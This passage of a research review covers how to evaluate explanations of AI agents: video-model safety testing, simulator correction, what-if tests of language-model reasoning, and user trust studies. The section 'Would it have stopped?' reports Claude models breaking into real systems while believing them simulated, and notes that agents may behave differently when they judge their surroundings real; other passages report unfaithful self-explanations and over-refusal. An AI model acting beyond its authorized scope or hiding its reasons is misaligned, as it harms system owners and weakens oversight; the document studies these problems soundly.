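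Like the hostile ice of Saulières and colleagues, the method looks for unlucky outcomes that the environment allows, but a learned model determines what is allowed. Seo and colleagues first tried it on a simulated car whose steering reversed at random a fifth of the time. They knew the car's true rules, so they could work out which of 5,000 action sequences might end in a crash. The method detected most of the dangerous sequences and raised few false alarms. When they removed the plausibility term, false alarms became common.

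They then used 100 recorded failures of a robot arm. Unsteered videos predicted failure in 54% of these cases and steered videos in 94%. But every case was a real failure, so a method that always generated failures would have scored 100%. It is somewhat reassuring that steering made coffee beans spill from an open bag but not from a closed one, where a spill was unlikely.

Seo and colleagues also used the method to retrain a robot policy on successful demonstrations. A demonstration kept its full weight if it still succeeded in the steered video and got a tenth of that weight if it failed. The policy's success rate rose from 39% to 71%.

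"Plausible" here means only that the video model can generate the event. A driving model that had never been trained on collisions did not generate them even when steered. If the search finds no accident, the action may be safe, or the model's training data may lack relevant examples.

### Correcting many simulations with a few real trials

If a simulator is wrong in a consistent way, real trials can correct it. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, test a policy in a large number of simulated situations and repeat a random selection of them on a real robot. They estimate the policy's real performance as

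average of all simulated scores + average of (real score − simulated score) in the repeated situations

Suppose the simulated scores average 0.50, and the real robot scores 0.12 higher on average when it repeats 60 of the situations. The estimate is then 0.62. The method also gives a confidence interval, a range that should contain the true average with a chosen probability.

Simulations help when the robot does well in the same situations in simulation as in reality. The difference between the simulated and real scores is then nearly constant, so a few real trials are enough to measure it. Otherwise, the difference varies so much that the simulations add nothing.

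| Policy and test | Correlation between real and simulated scores | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on one object, tested on many | 0.72 | over 25% |
| Trained on seven objects, four starting positions | 0.59 | over 20% |
| Same policy, only the three easier positions | −0.05 | none |

Each test used 60 pairs of real and simulated results, with a physics-based simulator rather than a video model. The last two rows show that the same simulator can be useful for one set of situations and useless for another. The strong correlations for the Veo simulator are between average success rates, but this method needs real and simulated results to agree on individual situations, so the correlations don't show whether Veo would save real trials in this way.

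The correction also applies only to the kinds of situation in the sample. If all the real trials took place in a tidy laboratory, the estimate would be valid only for tidy laboratories. And because the estimate is an average, it can't confirm that a particular simulated accident would really happen.

### A cup that was not there

One way to check a video model is to ask it for something that can't happen. *RoboTrustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,207 image-instruction pairs, most of them based on real robot recordings. In 228 pairs, the instruction is impossible, for example because it mentions an object that isn't in the picture. Li and colleagues call these instructions "counterfactual", meaning that they contradict the scene. In another 101 pairs, the instruction is to cause damage or attack someone.

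People rated 1,260 videos from seven models. The next table shows how fully the robot appeared to complete its task, from 0 to 1. A high score on an impossible instruction is a bad sign, because the model must have invented something.

| Video model | Ordinary instructions | Impossible instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Kling-v2.6 | 0.842 | 0.725 |
| Cosmos-2B | 0.750 | 0.483 |
| Wan2.2 | 0.683 | 0.378 |
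| Cosmos-14B | 0.658 | 0.504 |
| Veo-3.1-Fast | 0.650 | 0.633 |
| HunyuanVideo-1.5 | 0.600 | 0.489 |
| LingBot-World | 0.600 | 0.396 |

Kling-v2.6 was the best at ordinary tasks and also the most likely to appear to complete impossible ones. When an instruction mentioned a white cup that was not in the scene, the model added one and showed the robot moving it. A low rate of apparent success on impossible tasks doesn't prove that a model is accurate either, since it may just fail at many tasks.

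Automated scoring could miss such inventions. People rated the realism of Kling's videos at 0.608 for ordinary instructions and 0.374 for impossible ones. The language model GPT-5.4, which scored the full set of videos, gave scores of 0.789 and 0.782, respectively. Choromanski and colleagues hope to replace their human judges with a model of this general kind.

Li and colleagues also rated two models from 1 (worst) to 5 (best) on how well they suppressed unsafe behaviour, using ten videos for each model and type of instruction.

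| Video model | Damage to surroundings | Attacks on people |
|---|---|---|
| Kling-v2.6 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| Veo-3.1-Fast | 2.3 | 2.6 |

These low scores matter if a robot learns from the videos or copies them. But a high score would be a fault in a simulator for safety tests. If a policy moves the gripper into someone's hand, the simulator has to show the contact, because leaving it out would hide the danger. The models in this benchmark receive a written instruction and generate the robot's movements, whereas the Veo simulator receives movements that a policy has chosen. The benchmark therefore shows that video models can alter a scene to fit an instruction, but it doesn't measure how accurately they predict the results of given movements.

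### From a simulated failure to a real one

A failure in a simulator only suggests a fault in the agent until somebody reproduces it outside the simulator. The policy may have caused the failure, but so may an error in the simulation, such as a spurious object or incorrect physics. Even if the simulation is accurate, the situation may never arise in actual use.

How much we learn from repeating a test depends on where it is repeated. The driving agent ran over distracted pedestrians in a second simulated world, which ruled out the generated images as the cause but did not show what the agent would do on a real road. The laptop test is stronger evidence because it used the real robot with real props, although Choromanski and colleagues acknowledge that props can't fully represent real situations. Some agents may also behave differently depending on whether they judge their surroundings to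 be real, and language-model agents have misjudged this.

A single failure is enough to justify some precautions. For example, anyone who sees the simulated robot close a laptop on a pair of scissors has good reason to clear the keyboard before the robot closes a laptop. But deciding whether the robot is safe to leave alone in an office requires trials in that office or a very similar one.

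## Do what-if explanations work for language-model agents?

An agent that runs on a language model has states, actions and a policy like any other. Its state is all the text it has received so far, including instructions, a user's messages and the results of earlier actions, and can run to many pages. Its actions are words or *tool calls*, which make other software run a search or delete a file, for example. Developers train the policy first on large amounts of text and then partly by reinforcement learning. The agent usually picks its actions partly by chance, so a what-if question has to be about how often it would take a given action.

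A language-model agent's state is easy to change, because anyone can edit the text it is given and run the model again. The agent can also state its reasons in plain language, but those reasons are more output from the same model and may have little to do with what produced the action. An investigator can test a stated reason by changing only the factor it names, running the model many times and checking whether the action becomes less common.

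### First on the list

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, give an example of a model's stated reason that doesn't explain its choice. Qwen3-8B, a small language model, was given a prompt to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 attempts, and its written reasoning mentioned that the show had been a big hit. The show was also first on the list. When the researchers moved it to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 attempts. Picking two shows at random would include it about as often, so its fame seems to have had little effect on the choice.

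In another case, the model Gemma-3-27B had to explain a program that contained this function:

```
function randomNum(max, min) {
  return Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min;
}
```

Given the inputs 10 and 2, the function returns a whole number from 2 to 11, but Gemma usually wrote that it returns a number from 2 to 9. The researchers edited the program to find out why.

| Change to the program | Wrong range |
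|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| Rename "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" | 3% |
| Rename them to "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| Add a comment on what the two inputs do | 73% |
| Remove the rest of the program | 93% |

The names misled the model. Someone who knows this can rename the inputs instead of relying on a comment, which hardly helps.

### Thousands of small experiments

Karvonen and colleagues built a system called CHIVE to run such investigations automatically.

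1. A language model answers thousands of prompts, 30 times each. Most of the prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.
2. An investigator, usually the model Claude Opus 4.6, looks for unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of the answers to a prompt.
3. The investigator edits the prompt in 10 to 15 ways and collects 30 new answers each time. Another model checks every answer for the behaviour.
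4. A judge rates how well the experiments support the investigator's explanation.

The researchers judge claims against the measured results rather than the written explanations, because many of the explanations are probably incomplete or partly wrong. Each test item is a claim that a particular edit would change the frequency of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. The researchers count a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was 15 or less, and drop everything in between. The false claims come from hypotheses that the investigator thought worth testing, so they aren't obviously wrong.

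Most of this material is single answers from a chatbot rather than long runs by an agent. A second set of prompts is closer to agent use and comes from PETRI, a tool that puts models through simulated conversations with simulated tools. The main results are also limited to behaviour with a fairly clear cause.

Karvonen and colleagues first tested three tools that translate a network's internal activity into words or lists of concepts. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each predicted the effects of edits no better with these tools than by reading the transcript alone. The tools' output usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but one tool that writes free-form descriptions explicitly linked them as cause and effect for only 0.6% of the claims in which the edit mattered.

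### Asking the model itself

Researchers tested whether language models can predict what would change their own answers. They added hints, such as a professor's opinion, to some questions and asked the model whether removing the hint would change its answer. Qwen3-8B almost always answered yes, whether or not this was true, while the much larger Qwen3.5-397B usually answered no.

Training on tens of thousands of CHIVE claims improved both models' predictions, even on these hints, which the training had not covered. On new CHIVE claims, the trained models did about as well as Opus 4.8, which had only read the same transcript. The researchers also trained Qwen3-8B and a Llama model to predict each other. Each predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself, so there was no sign that a model has special access to the causes of its own behaviour.

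For a user who can run the edit and see its effect, an answer to "why did you do that?" would be more useful than a yes-or-no prediction, because it could mention a cause the user hadn't thought of. Karvonen and colleagues therefore trained the models to write such explanations, then gave the explanations to five other language models that had to predict the effects of edits.

Explanations from the untrained models helped none of these predictors. Those from the trained models helped the weakest predictors but made the strongest ones less accurate. The trained models' explanations were confident and specific but often wrong, and the strong predictors already did well without them.

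### Two points more accurate

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested 28 people. Each saw a yes-or-no question with GPT-4's answer and predicted GPT-4's answer to an altered question, first without its explanation and then with it. Accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, while average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5.

Accuracy didn't rise for two of the seven kinds of altered question, although the paper's abstract describes a consistent improvement. Some of the small overall gain could also have come from people looking at the questions a second time. People sometimes abandoned a correct prediction because the explanation contained a plausible detail that didn't affect GPT-4's next answer.

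Hong and Roth ran similar tests with language models as predictors. The stronger model's accuracy rose by about 15 points and the weaker model's by 31. The models could apparently decline to guess, which may partly explain why their results differed from people's. On the questions that people also answered, the models' predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. A large gain for an automated predictor is therefore weak evidence that an explanation will help a person.

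### Predictors that skip the explanation

An automated predictor can even get a good score without using the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict which label a text classifier had given a text, such as "dentist", "physician" or "surgeon" for a biography. The classifier had mislabelled half of the selected texts, so a predictor that always gave the correct label would score 50%.

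Predictors given only the task and the possible labels scored above 70% on several datasets. They had solved the task themselves and made many of the same mistakes as the classifier. Adding explanations changed few of their predictions.

One remedy is to replace the labels with names such as "Class_0", so that the predictor can't simply choose the right profession. But then an explanation can raise the score just by revealing that Class_0 means "surgeon". Poché and colleagues tried explanations that revealed only what the labels meant and nothing about how the classifier works, and these explanations beat every other concept-based method.

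The researchers recommend using difficult tasks, more cases where the model is wrong, several predictors, and a comparison with an explanation that only gives away the answer. Their predictors were fairly small and didn't reason step by step, so larger ones may make better use of explanations.

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, a second paper by Hong and Roth (2026), finds a related problem. When a predictor could read a model's step-by-step reasoning about one question, it predicted the model's answer to another question about the same passage 18 to 24 points more accurately. Explanations that the model wrote after answering added only about 3 to 4 points. But reasoning from a Llama model improved predictions of other models' answers by about 18 points on average, compared with 24 for Llama's own answers. Roughly three-quarters of the benefit therefore seems to come from information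 about the passage rather than about Llama.

The CHIVE tests are less open to this shortcut. They concern unexpected behaviour, so knowing the right answer to the original prompt doesn't reveal what the model will do. They also compare each predictor's results with its results when it reads only the transcript.

### Rewarding agreement

Developers can reward a model when its own explanations are accurate, instead of teaching it to copy an investigator's explanations. Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) do this with reinforcement learning in *Self-CTRL*.

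1. The model describes how it handles a type of request, such as requests that encourage discrimination.
2. Separately, it responds to a specific request of that type. It can't see the description while it responds, or the response while it writes the description.
3. A program or a group of language-model judges scores how well the description fits the response. This score is the main reward.
4. Training changes the descriptions, the behaviour or both.

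A number λ between 0 and 1 sets the balance:

total loss = λ · behaviour loss + (1 − λ) · explanation loss

Training adjusts only the explanations to match the behaviour when λ = 0, and only the behaviour to match the explanations when λ = 1.

The first experiment used imaginary coins, each with its own chance of landing heads. The model had learned to produce realistic sequences of flips for 100 coins, but it had been told the chance of heads for only half of them. Self-CTRL rewarded it for stating a chance that fitted its own flips. On ten coins left out of this training, the match between the stated chance and the model's flips rose from an R² of 0.24 to 0.64, where 1 would be perfect. A model given the true chances for all the other coins reached 0.62.

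In the second experiment, a Llama model described which requests it would refuse, and Gemini, another language model, wrote new requests to test the description.

| What the training changed | Refused when its description implied it would | Carried out harmful requests | Refused harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 36% | 15% | 1% |
| Explanations | 92% | under 15% | 3% |
| Both | 91% | 3.5% | 7% |
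| Behaviour | 62% | 0.5% | 10% |

Training the behaviour made the model much safer, but also made it refuse ten times as many harmless requests. The abstract understates this by saying that such refusals did not increase "substantially".

Safer behaviour didn't always make the descriptions more useful either. Gemini also predicted the model's responses to 400 borderline requests, with and without the description. After explanation training, the description reduced Gemini's errors by 81%, but after behaviour training it increased them by 29%.

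A vague explanation can also agree easily with a model's behaviour. In early attempts, the model often claimed to follow the principle "be safe" in every situation, which fits almost any response. Pres and colleagues had to ask for specific conditions and add further rewards to prevent this. The method also depends on the requests used in training. One Qwen model complied with nearly everything, so there were no refusals to test its description against. The researchers expect the method to miss rare behaviour, and they did not test it on requests designed to defeat it or with human users.

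This kind of description covers a class of requests, so it is closer to a global explanation than to a reason for one action. It can predict refusals accurately without identifying which words in a particular request caused the refusal.

### Looking ahead on a computer

A *computer-use agent* operates a browser or desktop as a person would, and some of its actions are hard to undo. *R-WoM* (Mei, Guo and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a language model as a world model. When the agent is unsure what to do, it proposes several actions. For each one, the world model writes a prediction of the next few steps, using tutorials that the program has looked up. It then ranks the predictions, and the agent takes the action with the highest-ranked one.

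The tutorials matter because language models often lack information about how a particular program works. The plans of three models from 2024 and 2025 matched the correct procedure 50% to 65% of the time without tutorials and 85% to 95% with them. On a selection of desktop tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded 38.5% of the time with R-WoM, 31.2% with an earlier world-model method and 28.5% without looking ahead. Success was highest when the model looked about three steps ahead and fell when it looked further.

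These predictions could make good explanations. They are already in words, and the agent uses them to choose, so they are evidence of what it expected. They also cover the actions it rejected, so they could help answer "why not" questions. But Mei and colleagues use them only to choose actions, and nobody appears to have tested them on users as explanations. The predictions can also be wrong, and Imgrund, Wimbauer and colleagues (2026) warn in *False Prophets* that such errors can mislead an agent into harmful actions.

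### Would it have stopped?

During security tests, several of Anthropic's Claude models broke into real computer systems. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In July 2026 the company largely accepted the models' explanation that they thought the targets were simulated. Testing that explanation means finding out whether a model would have acted differently if its surroundings had looked real. In an assessment published in September 2026, Anthropic tried to do this by editing the record of what a model had seen and running the model again from that point. In the most serious case, involving Claude Mythos 5, stronger signs of a real system changed what the model wrote but did not significantly change what it did. At one point in the record, the share of runs in which it wrote that the target might be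 real rose from about 11% to 88%. It abandoned its original plan only after an unambiguous statement that the system was on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to continue in 22% of runs. When separate copies of the model saw each piece of evidence alone, they judged 79% of it to come from real systems, but during the incident the model had clearly recognised such evidence in only 1% of its actions. The assessment therefore answered the what-if question for Mythos 5 at the points tested. More realistic surroundings would probably not have stopped it, but being told plainly that the system was on the public internet would have stopped the original plan. The new runs covered only a few steps and used another model to imitate the outside systems, and they can't establish what Mythos 5 believed.

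## Do these explanations make users trust agents for the right reasons?

An explanation can be accurate and still leave a user relying on an agent at the wrong times. To test for this, researchers must separate three things often called trust. *Reported trust* is how much people say they trust an agent, usually on a questionnaire. *Reliance*, or demonstrated trust, is how often they follow the agent's advice or let it decide. *Calibrated trust* is high where the agent is reliable and low where it is not, so measuring it also requires measuring how well the agent performs.

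### Fifty right answers or sixty

Suppose an agent advises a warehouse worker on 100 orders, half of them routine and half unusual. The agent gives correct advice on 70% of the routine orders and 30% of the unusual ones. Without the agent, the worker would be right half the time on either kind.

| When the worker follows the agent | Right on routine orders | Right on unusual orders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
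| Always | 35 | 15 | 50 |
| Never | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| Only on routine orders | 35 | 25 | 60 |
| Only on unusual orders | 25 | 15 | 40 |

A worker who follows the agent only on routine orders makes ten more correct decisions than one who always follows it or one who ignores it. Yet that worker and the one who always follows the agent might both rate their trust at 4 out of 5. Counting how often people rely on the agent can also hide differences in performance. Someone who follows it only on routine orders relies on it exactly as often as someone who follows it only on unusual ones, but gets 20 more orders right.

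An explanation that persuaded a sceptical worker to follow the agent on every order would raise reported trust and reliance but add no correct decisions. Teaching a trusting worker to ignore the agent on unusual orders would lower reliance but add ten correct decisions. A study that counts more trust as success would rate the first explanation higher. It could also miss a real improvement if trust rose for routine orders and fell for unusual ones, because average trust might not change.

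### What a trust questionnaire measures

Several of the agent studies use a trust scale by Robert Hoffman and colleagues. In the version that Singh and colleagues used, people rate eight statements from 1 to 5. Seven express trust and one expresses wariness ("I am wary of the tool"), so the researchers reverse the score for that one. The final score measures how much a user trusts the agent, so a user who has correctly noticed that an agent is dangerous will get a low score even though the explanation worked.

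Other researchers word their trust questions differently, which can change what a high score means. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) concerns agents that choose actions from explicit beliefs, desires and intentions instead of learning from rewards. Participants rated the statement "I trust the autonomous system" after every scenario and completed a longer scale based on Hoffman's only after the third. The researchers also measured how much each person trusts technology in general, which matters because someone who trusts most machines may give high ratings whatever the explanation.

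In *CausalXRL* (2026), participants rated how confident they were that the agents would act as the explanations described, whether they could anticipate the agents' next moves, and whether the explanations fitted the agents' strategies. The average ratings were high, from 4.00 to 4.75, and the paper counts them as trust. But the ratings are mostly about the explanation. Participants could correctly give the highest ratings even if an agent always drove into a wall, as long as the explanation always predicted it.

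Schleibaum, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *ADESSE*, asked people whether the explanations let them know how reliable and how trustworthy an agent was. This is closer to measuring calibration, although the answers are still opinions. Their agent predicts where passengers will want a taxi and advises the driver where to go next. ADESSE shows a map of predicted demand relative to the taxis available. An arrow in each cell shows the recommended move, and is darker where the choice matters more. ADESSE also lists the main factors behind the predictions. In a game, 28 people made twelve moves with ADESSE and twelve with a set of five saliency maps.

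Participants rated ADESSE significantly higher on both statements and took about 27% less time to choose. They also earned more points (98.18 against 90.18), and the abstract lists this among the findings, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.0796). The researchers recorded how often people followed the advice, a direct measure of reliance, but did not include it in their main results. They also assumed a competent and honest adviser, so the study can't show whether the explanations would have helped people recognize a poor one.

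### Who should play?

Researchers can learn more by giving people something to lose. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, let participants choose whether an agent or they themselves would play a final game, and paid a bonus in proportion to the score. The agent crosses a grid, collecting coloured balls and avoiding lava. The study had 280 participants after exclusions and went as follows:

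1. The participant watches the agent play and corrects moves that seem wrong.
2. A program picks the policy that agrees best with the corrections from a small set of ready-trained ones. This "update" may be better or worse than the old policy.
3. The participant watches the old and new policies side by side on one board, then accepts or rejects the update.
4. After five such rounds, the participant decides who plays for the bonus.

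One group watched the two policies on the board they had just corrected, another on a random board, and a third on the board where the policies' scores differed most. A control group received only a notice that the agent had changed, and had to accept every update.

Some updates made the agent worse on average across 18 boards. People who had watched the corrected board recognised only 42.0% of these updates, less than the 50% expected from guessing, while people who had watched the most revealing board recognised 72.7%. The groups were about equally satisfied with what they had seen. Those who watched the corrected board gave the highest ratings for seeing how their feedback had changed the agent, even though they missed most of the harmful updates.

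People who saw the most revealing boards also chose the agent for the final game most often, but the difference was significant only compared with the random boards, and only in a one-sided test. A better sign of calibration is that, within this group, people who let the agent play had better agents than those who played themselves (p = 0.006). The other groups showed no such difference. But the right choice also depends on how well the person plays, and Solomon and colleagues do not report whether people who chose the agent earned more than they would have alone.

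The method is also hard to apply in practice, because the program has to score both policies by what the user wants to find the most revealing board. In the experiment, the researchers set the values of the balls and the lava, so the program had them. A system with equally good information about a real user's preferences could simply tell the user which policy was better.

### Guessing Ms. Pacman's goal

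People can pick the right agent without knowing what it is trying to do, but a user who is wrong about its goal is likely to trust it in the wrong situations. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, tested whether explanations reveal the goal. They trained agents to play the Atari game Ms. Pacman with four different rewards:

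- eating dots
- eating energy pills and the ghosts that these make edible
- surviving
- losing a life as quickly as possible

In the study, 100 people saw screens from the game, each with an explanation of an agent's decision, and answered which of the four goals the agent was pursuing. Each person answered four questions with each of four explanation methods. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. Participants also rated their confidence in each answer and, from 1 to 5, how well each method helped them understand the goal.

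| Method | What it shows | Correct | Answers given confidently | Confident answers that were correct | Felt understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset Similarity Explanation | Video of the agent playing on from a similar moment in training | 53.0% | 68% | 57% | 3.56 |
| TRD Summarisation | Rewards the agent expects over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 45% | 37% | 3.01 |
| Optimal Action Description | The next action, in words | 28.7% | 55% | 28% | 3.50 |
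| SARFA | Saliency map for the next action | 22.5% | 47% | 24% | 3.23 |

People were often confident in wrong answers. With the saliency maps, they were confident about almost half of their answers, but fewer than a quarter of those were correct. With the action descriptions, they felt "very confident" about 48 answers, and only 20.8% of those were correct.

Towers and colleagues found no correlation between how well people felt they understood an explanation and how often they were right. People rated their understanding of the videos and the action descriptions almost equally, although their accuracy with the two differed by 24 points. They gave the reward forecasts the lowest rating but had the second-highest accuracy with them.

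The agent that tried to die is especially relevant to trust, because nobody who recognised its goal would want to rely on it. With the reward forecasts, people identified this goal about half the time, because this was the only agent that expected negative rewards. For the other three goals, they did little better than guessing. With the videos, people gave 45 correct answers about this agent, but they answered 28 times that it was hunting pills and ghosts and 21 times that it was trying to survive. With the saliency maps, the most common answer was that it was eating dots. The most common answer with these maps was wrong for all four goals, which suggests that people misread them in a consistent way rather than guessing.

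None of the four methods was counterfactual, so the study doesn't show how well people would identify goals from counterfactual states or trajectories. The winning method showed the most of the agent's actual play, which alone may explain its advantage. The survey had no attention checks after the introduction, some participants found the descriptions confusing, and the agents sometimes played badly even by the standard of their own goals.

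### Testing what people can do

Gyevnar and Towers (2025) argue in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that researchers rely too much on people's opinions of explanations. Ratings depend on how the questions are worded and who answers them. They show which explanation people prefer, but researchers often treat a high rating as proof that an explanation serves a purpose they never tested. Gyevnar and Towers want researchers to decide which users an explanation is for and what it should help them do, then observe whether it changes what those users do.

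If a person is looking for faults in an agent, suggested tests include asking them to predict its next action, identify its goal, or find a change in the situation that would make it act differently. If the person works alongside the agent, researchers can measure the team's score or how often the two get in each other's way.

Each test has weaknesses. People may guess the agent's next action without any explanation, and predicting one action is little evidence that they understand how the agent plays a game lasting thousands of actions. A test is also pointless if the explanation contains the answer. This is a particular problem for counterfactual states, because people who have just seen a picture of a state where the agent would turn left can use it to answer a question about what would make the agent turn left. Gajcin and Dusparic avoided this problem in their study of RACCER by testing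 people on new states without explanations.

Gyevnar and Towers also recommend a comparison group that gets either no explanation or only a plain description of the agent's next action. The Ms. Pacman study had no group without explanations, but it did test plain action descriptions. People scored barely above chance with these descriptions and 24 points higher with the videos, so the videos were a real gain over being told what the agent does next.

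Some researchers see a use for ratings alongside tests, because they can then check whether people are confident when they are right. Someone who strongly believes something false may be worse off than someone who got no explanation. But most of these tests measure understanding, and people who understand an agent better don't necessarily rely on it more wisely. The RACCER group predicted actions better than the comparison group but was no better at choosing between agents.

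### A range instead of a single value

Two studies from 2026 test counterfactual explanations of models that make one prediction from one set of facts. These models do not act over time, so the results may not carry over to agents.

Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, had 236 people estimate house prices with help from an AI model. One group saw no explanations, and another saw how much each feature, such as garden size, contributed to the prediction. The other two groups saw feature values that would have lowered the predicted price by 50,000. One of these groups saw a single value for each feature (a living area of 95 square metres, say), and the other saw a range (90 to 100 square metres).

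The participants did three tasks in turn:

| Task | Result for people who saw ranges |
|---|---|
| Estimate the true price, given the AI's prediction and the explanation | More accurate than the group without explanations |
| Estimate the true price and the AI's prediction, given only the facts about the house | No significant difference |
| Choose whether the AI's estimate or their own should count | Chose the AI more often than the group without explanations |

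Single values and feature scores made no significant difference to any of these. The paper found no significant differences between the types of explanation, although its abstract concludes that ranges are clearly superior. Single values narrowly missed significance on the first task (p = 0.079). One result just below the usual threshold and another just above it do not show that one method is better than the other.

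The evidence that ranges improved understanding is also weaker than it seems, because someone could estimate prices better just by staying closer to the AI's prediction, without knowing how the AI works. Guessing what the AI would predict tests understanding more directly, and the ranges did not help people do that.

The increase in reliance was probably useful here, because people tended to make larger errors on their own than when they followed the AI. This increase disappeared when the researchers hid three of the ten facts about the house, and people in every group then chose the AI more than half the time. But the researchers never varied the AI's accuracy. This is like testing the warehouse worker only on routine orders, where following the agent more is always better. Röber and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether people's trust was warranted.

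*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) describes an experiment in which members of the public judge an AI's classifications of 15 skin lesions. The researchers divide participants among five sets of cases so that the AI's performance can differ between sets, then compare people's trust with its performance on the cases they saw. Participants earn a bonus for accurately estimating the quality of the predictions, so they have no reason to exaggerate or hide their trust. Researchers could study trust in agents the same way, by showing some people good play and others poor play.

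### Formulas and opinions

Developers often compare counterfactual methods with computed measures, without asking users. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) checked whether seven common measures match people's judgements. The measures include how many features change, how large the changes are and how closely the result resembles real data. They generated 85 counterfactuals for models that predict whether a mushroom is edible, how obese a person is, or whether someone has heart disease. A total of 167 people rated the counterfactuals on qualities such as plausibility, detail and how satisfying they were. About 24 people rated each one.

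Across all 85, only one measure correlated significantly with people's overall ratings, at 0.31. This measure, called the "trust score", compares distances between data points and does not measure whether anyone trusts the model. The correlations for the other six measures were between -0.1 and 0.1.

The pattern also depended on the subject. Several measures correlated fairly strongly with ratings for mushrooms, a partly different set did for obesity, and none did for heart disease. Liedeker and colleagues conclude that people preferred small changes for mushrooms and fuller explanations for obesity. But the direction of these preferences is uncertain, because participants gave 1 for "definitely yes" and 4 for "definitely no", and the researchers don't mention reversing this scale before calculating the correlations.

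Combining the measures hardly improved predictions of the ratings. The best of 127 combinations accounted for a third of the variation in satisfaction ratings for the heart disease explanations, and using more than three or four measures made the predictions worse. But with only 25 or 30 explanations per subject, the study could reliably detect only strong relationships.

Researchers use similar measures for agents, such as the distance between two states or the number of features that change. A method could score better on these measures without users noticing any improvement. But the ratings in this study are opinions too, and nobody tested whether the best-rated explanations helped people make better decisions.

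### Trusting a stand-in

In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) explain an agent by training a simpler model to imitate it, and then ask people how much they trust the simpler model. For Ms. Pacman, they used a decision tree whose inputs are 16 numbers that a neural network extracts from the screen. The tree's branches are tests such as whether feature 13 is at most 0.81. The features have no meaning that a person could recognise.

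In the user study, 50 people worked out which action the tree would choose in four situations, then rated from 1 to 5 how much they would rely on its decisions. The first task tests whether people can follow the tree, which they could do perfectly without learning anything about why the agent turns left. The paper concludes that the method preserves people's trust, but it shows the ratings only as a chart and reports no comparison with the original agent. It is also unclear which tree people saw, because the questions give values for features 2, 4 and 12, but the tree printed in the paper begins with feature 13.

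Even a clear result would apply to the tree, which only imitates the agent. Qian and colleagues also used simple models to imitate agents that land a spacecraft. One tree chose the same action as its agent in 78% of situations but earned only 45.6% of the agent's reward. Another simple model agreed with the same agent in 73% of situations and earned 198.4% of its reward. A user who judged the agent by watching these models would trust it too little in the first case and too much in the second.

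### Useful, according to everyone

A bad explanation can also seem helpful. In the Space Invaders study by Olson and colleagues, all 60 participants found the explanations useful, while only one said the same of the video of the agents playing. Yet the half who saw real screens got no better at identifying the flawed agent. Nine of them picked the wrong agent both before and after the explanations, and the number who couldn't tell rose from two to seven. The explanations seem to have made these participants less sure rather than convincing them of something false.

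The people who saw generated screens did much better, but not always for the right reason. Of these 30 people, 27 correctly identified the flawed agent but only 18 could name what it couldn't see, so at least nine chose correctly without finding the flaw. They also had help that an ordinary user wouldn't get. They recorded which objects the agent seemed to notice on each of 20 screens, and the researchers showed them a chart of their answers before the final choice. Some participants said this chart influenced their decision most.

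Language models' explanations are a clearer case of confidence rising without much reason. In Hong and Roth's study, GPT-4's explanations raised people's accuracy by only two points, but raised their confidence by more than one point out of five.

Researchers could test whether merely receiving an explanation makes people trust an agent more by giving one group an *empty* explanation, which looks informative but contains nothing about the agent. For example, they could show a counterfactual state chosen without using the agent's policy. If trust rose as much with the empty explanation as with the real one, the real explanation's content would not be responsible for the increase. None of the agent studies in the next table included such a group. The notice that Solomon and colleagues gave their control group comes closest, but it wasn't presented as an explanation.

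### Did people see a bad agent?

A study can only show that an explanation calibrates trust if people could have trusted the agent too much as well as too little. The table compares the agent studies on this point.

| Study | People | Comparison | Measure of trust or reliance | Outcome | Good and bad agents? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olson and colleagues | 60 | Nearest real screens | Picking the flawed agent | 90% with generated screens, 47% with real ones | Yes |
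| Huber and colleagues | 81 | No counterfactuals; older method | Choosing an agent to play | No significant difference | Different goals, none faulty |
| Gajcin and Dusparic | 121 | GANterfactual-RL | Choosing an agent; rating trust | No significant difference in either | No, both fully trained |
| Amitai and colleagues | 115 and 49 | Reward bars; important moments | None | Not applicable | Different priorities, none faulty |
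| Alabdulkarim and colleagues | 81 | Action values; no explanation | Rating trust | Not the highest rating | No |
| Madumal and colleagues | 120 | Relevant variables; no explanation | Trust scale | No significant difference | No, one agent |
| Singh and colleagues | 70 | No generated pictures | Trust scale | Higher (p ≈ 0.034) | No, all failed |
| Shefin and colleagues | 270 | Values alone; plain graph | Choosing the safer agent | 81% with xSRL, 70% with values, 84% with plain graph | Yes |
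| Druce and colleagues | 18 | Game only | Rating trust | 3.32 against 2.6 (p = 0.058) | No, one brittle agent |
| Solomon and colleagues | 280 | Same board; random board; notice only | Rejecting harmful updates; choosing who plays | 72.7% of harmful updates recognised, 42.0% with same board | Yes |

Only three of the ten studies asked people to tell better agents from worse ones, and all three measured people's choices. Generated screens helped in one study, and revealing demonstrations helped in another. In the third, the full xSRL explanation did no better than a simpler graph. The demonstrations used by Solomon and colleagues show what a different policy would have done on the same board, but they are not counterfactual explanations in the usual sense.

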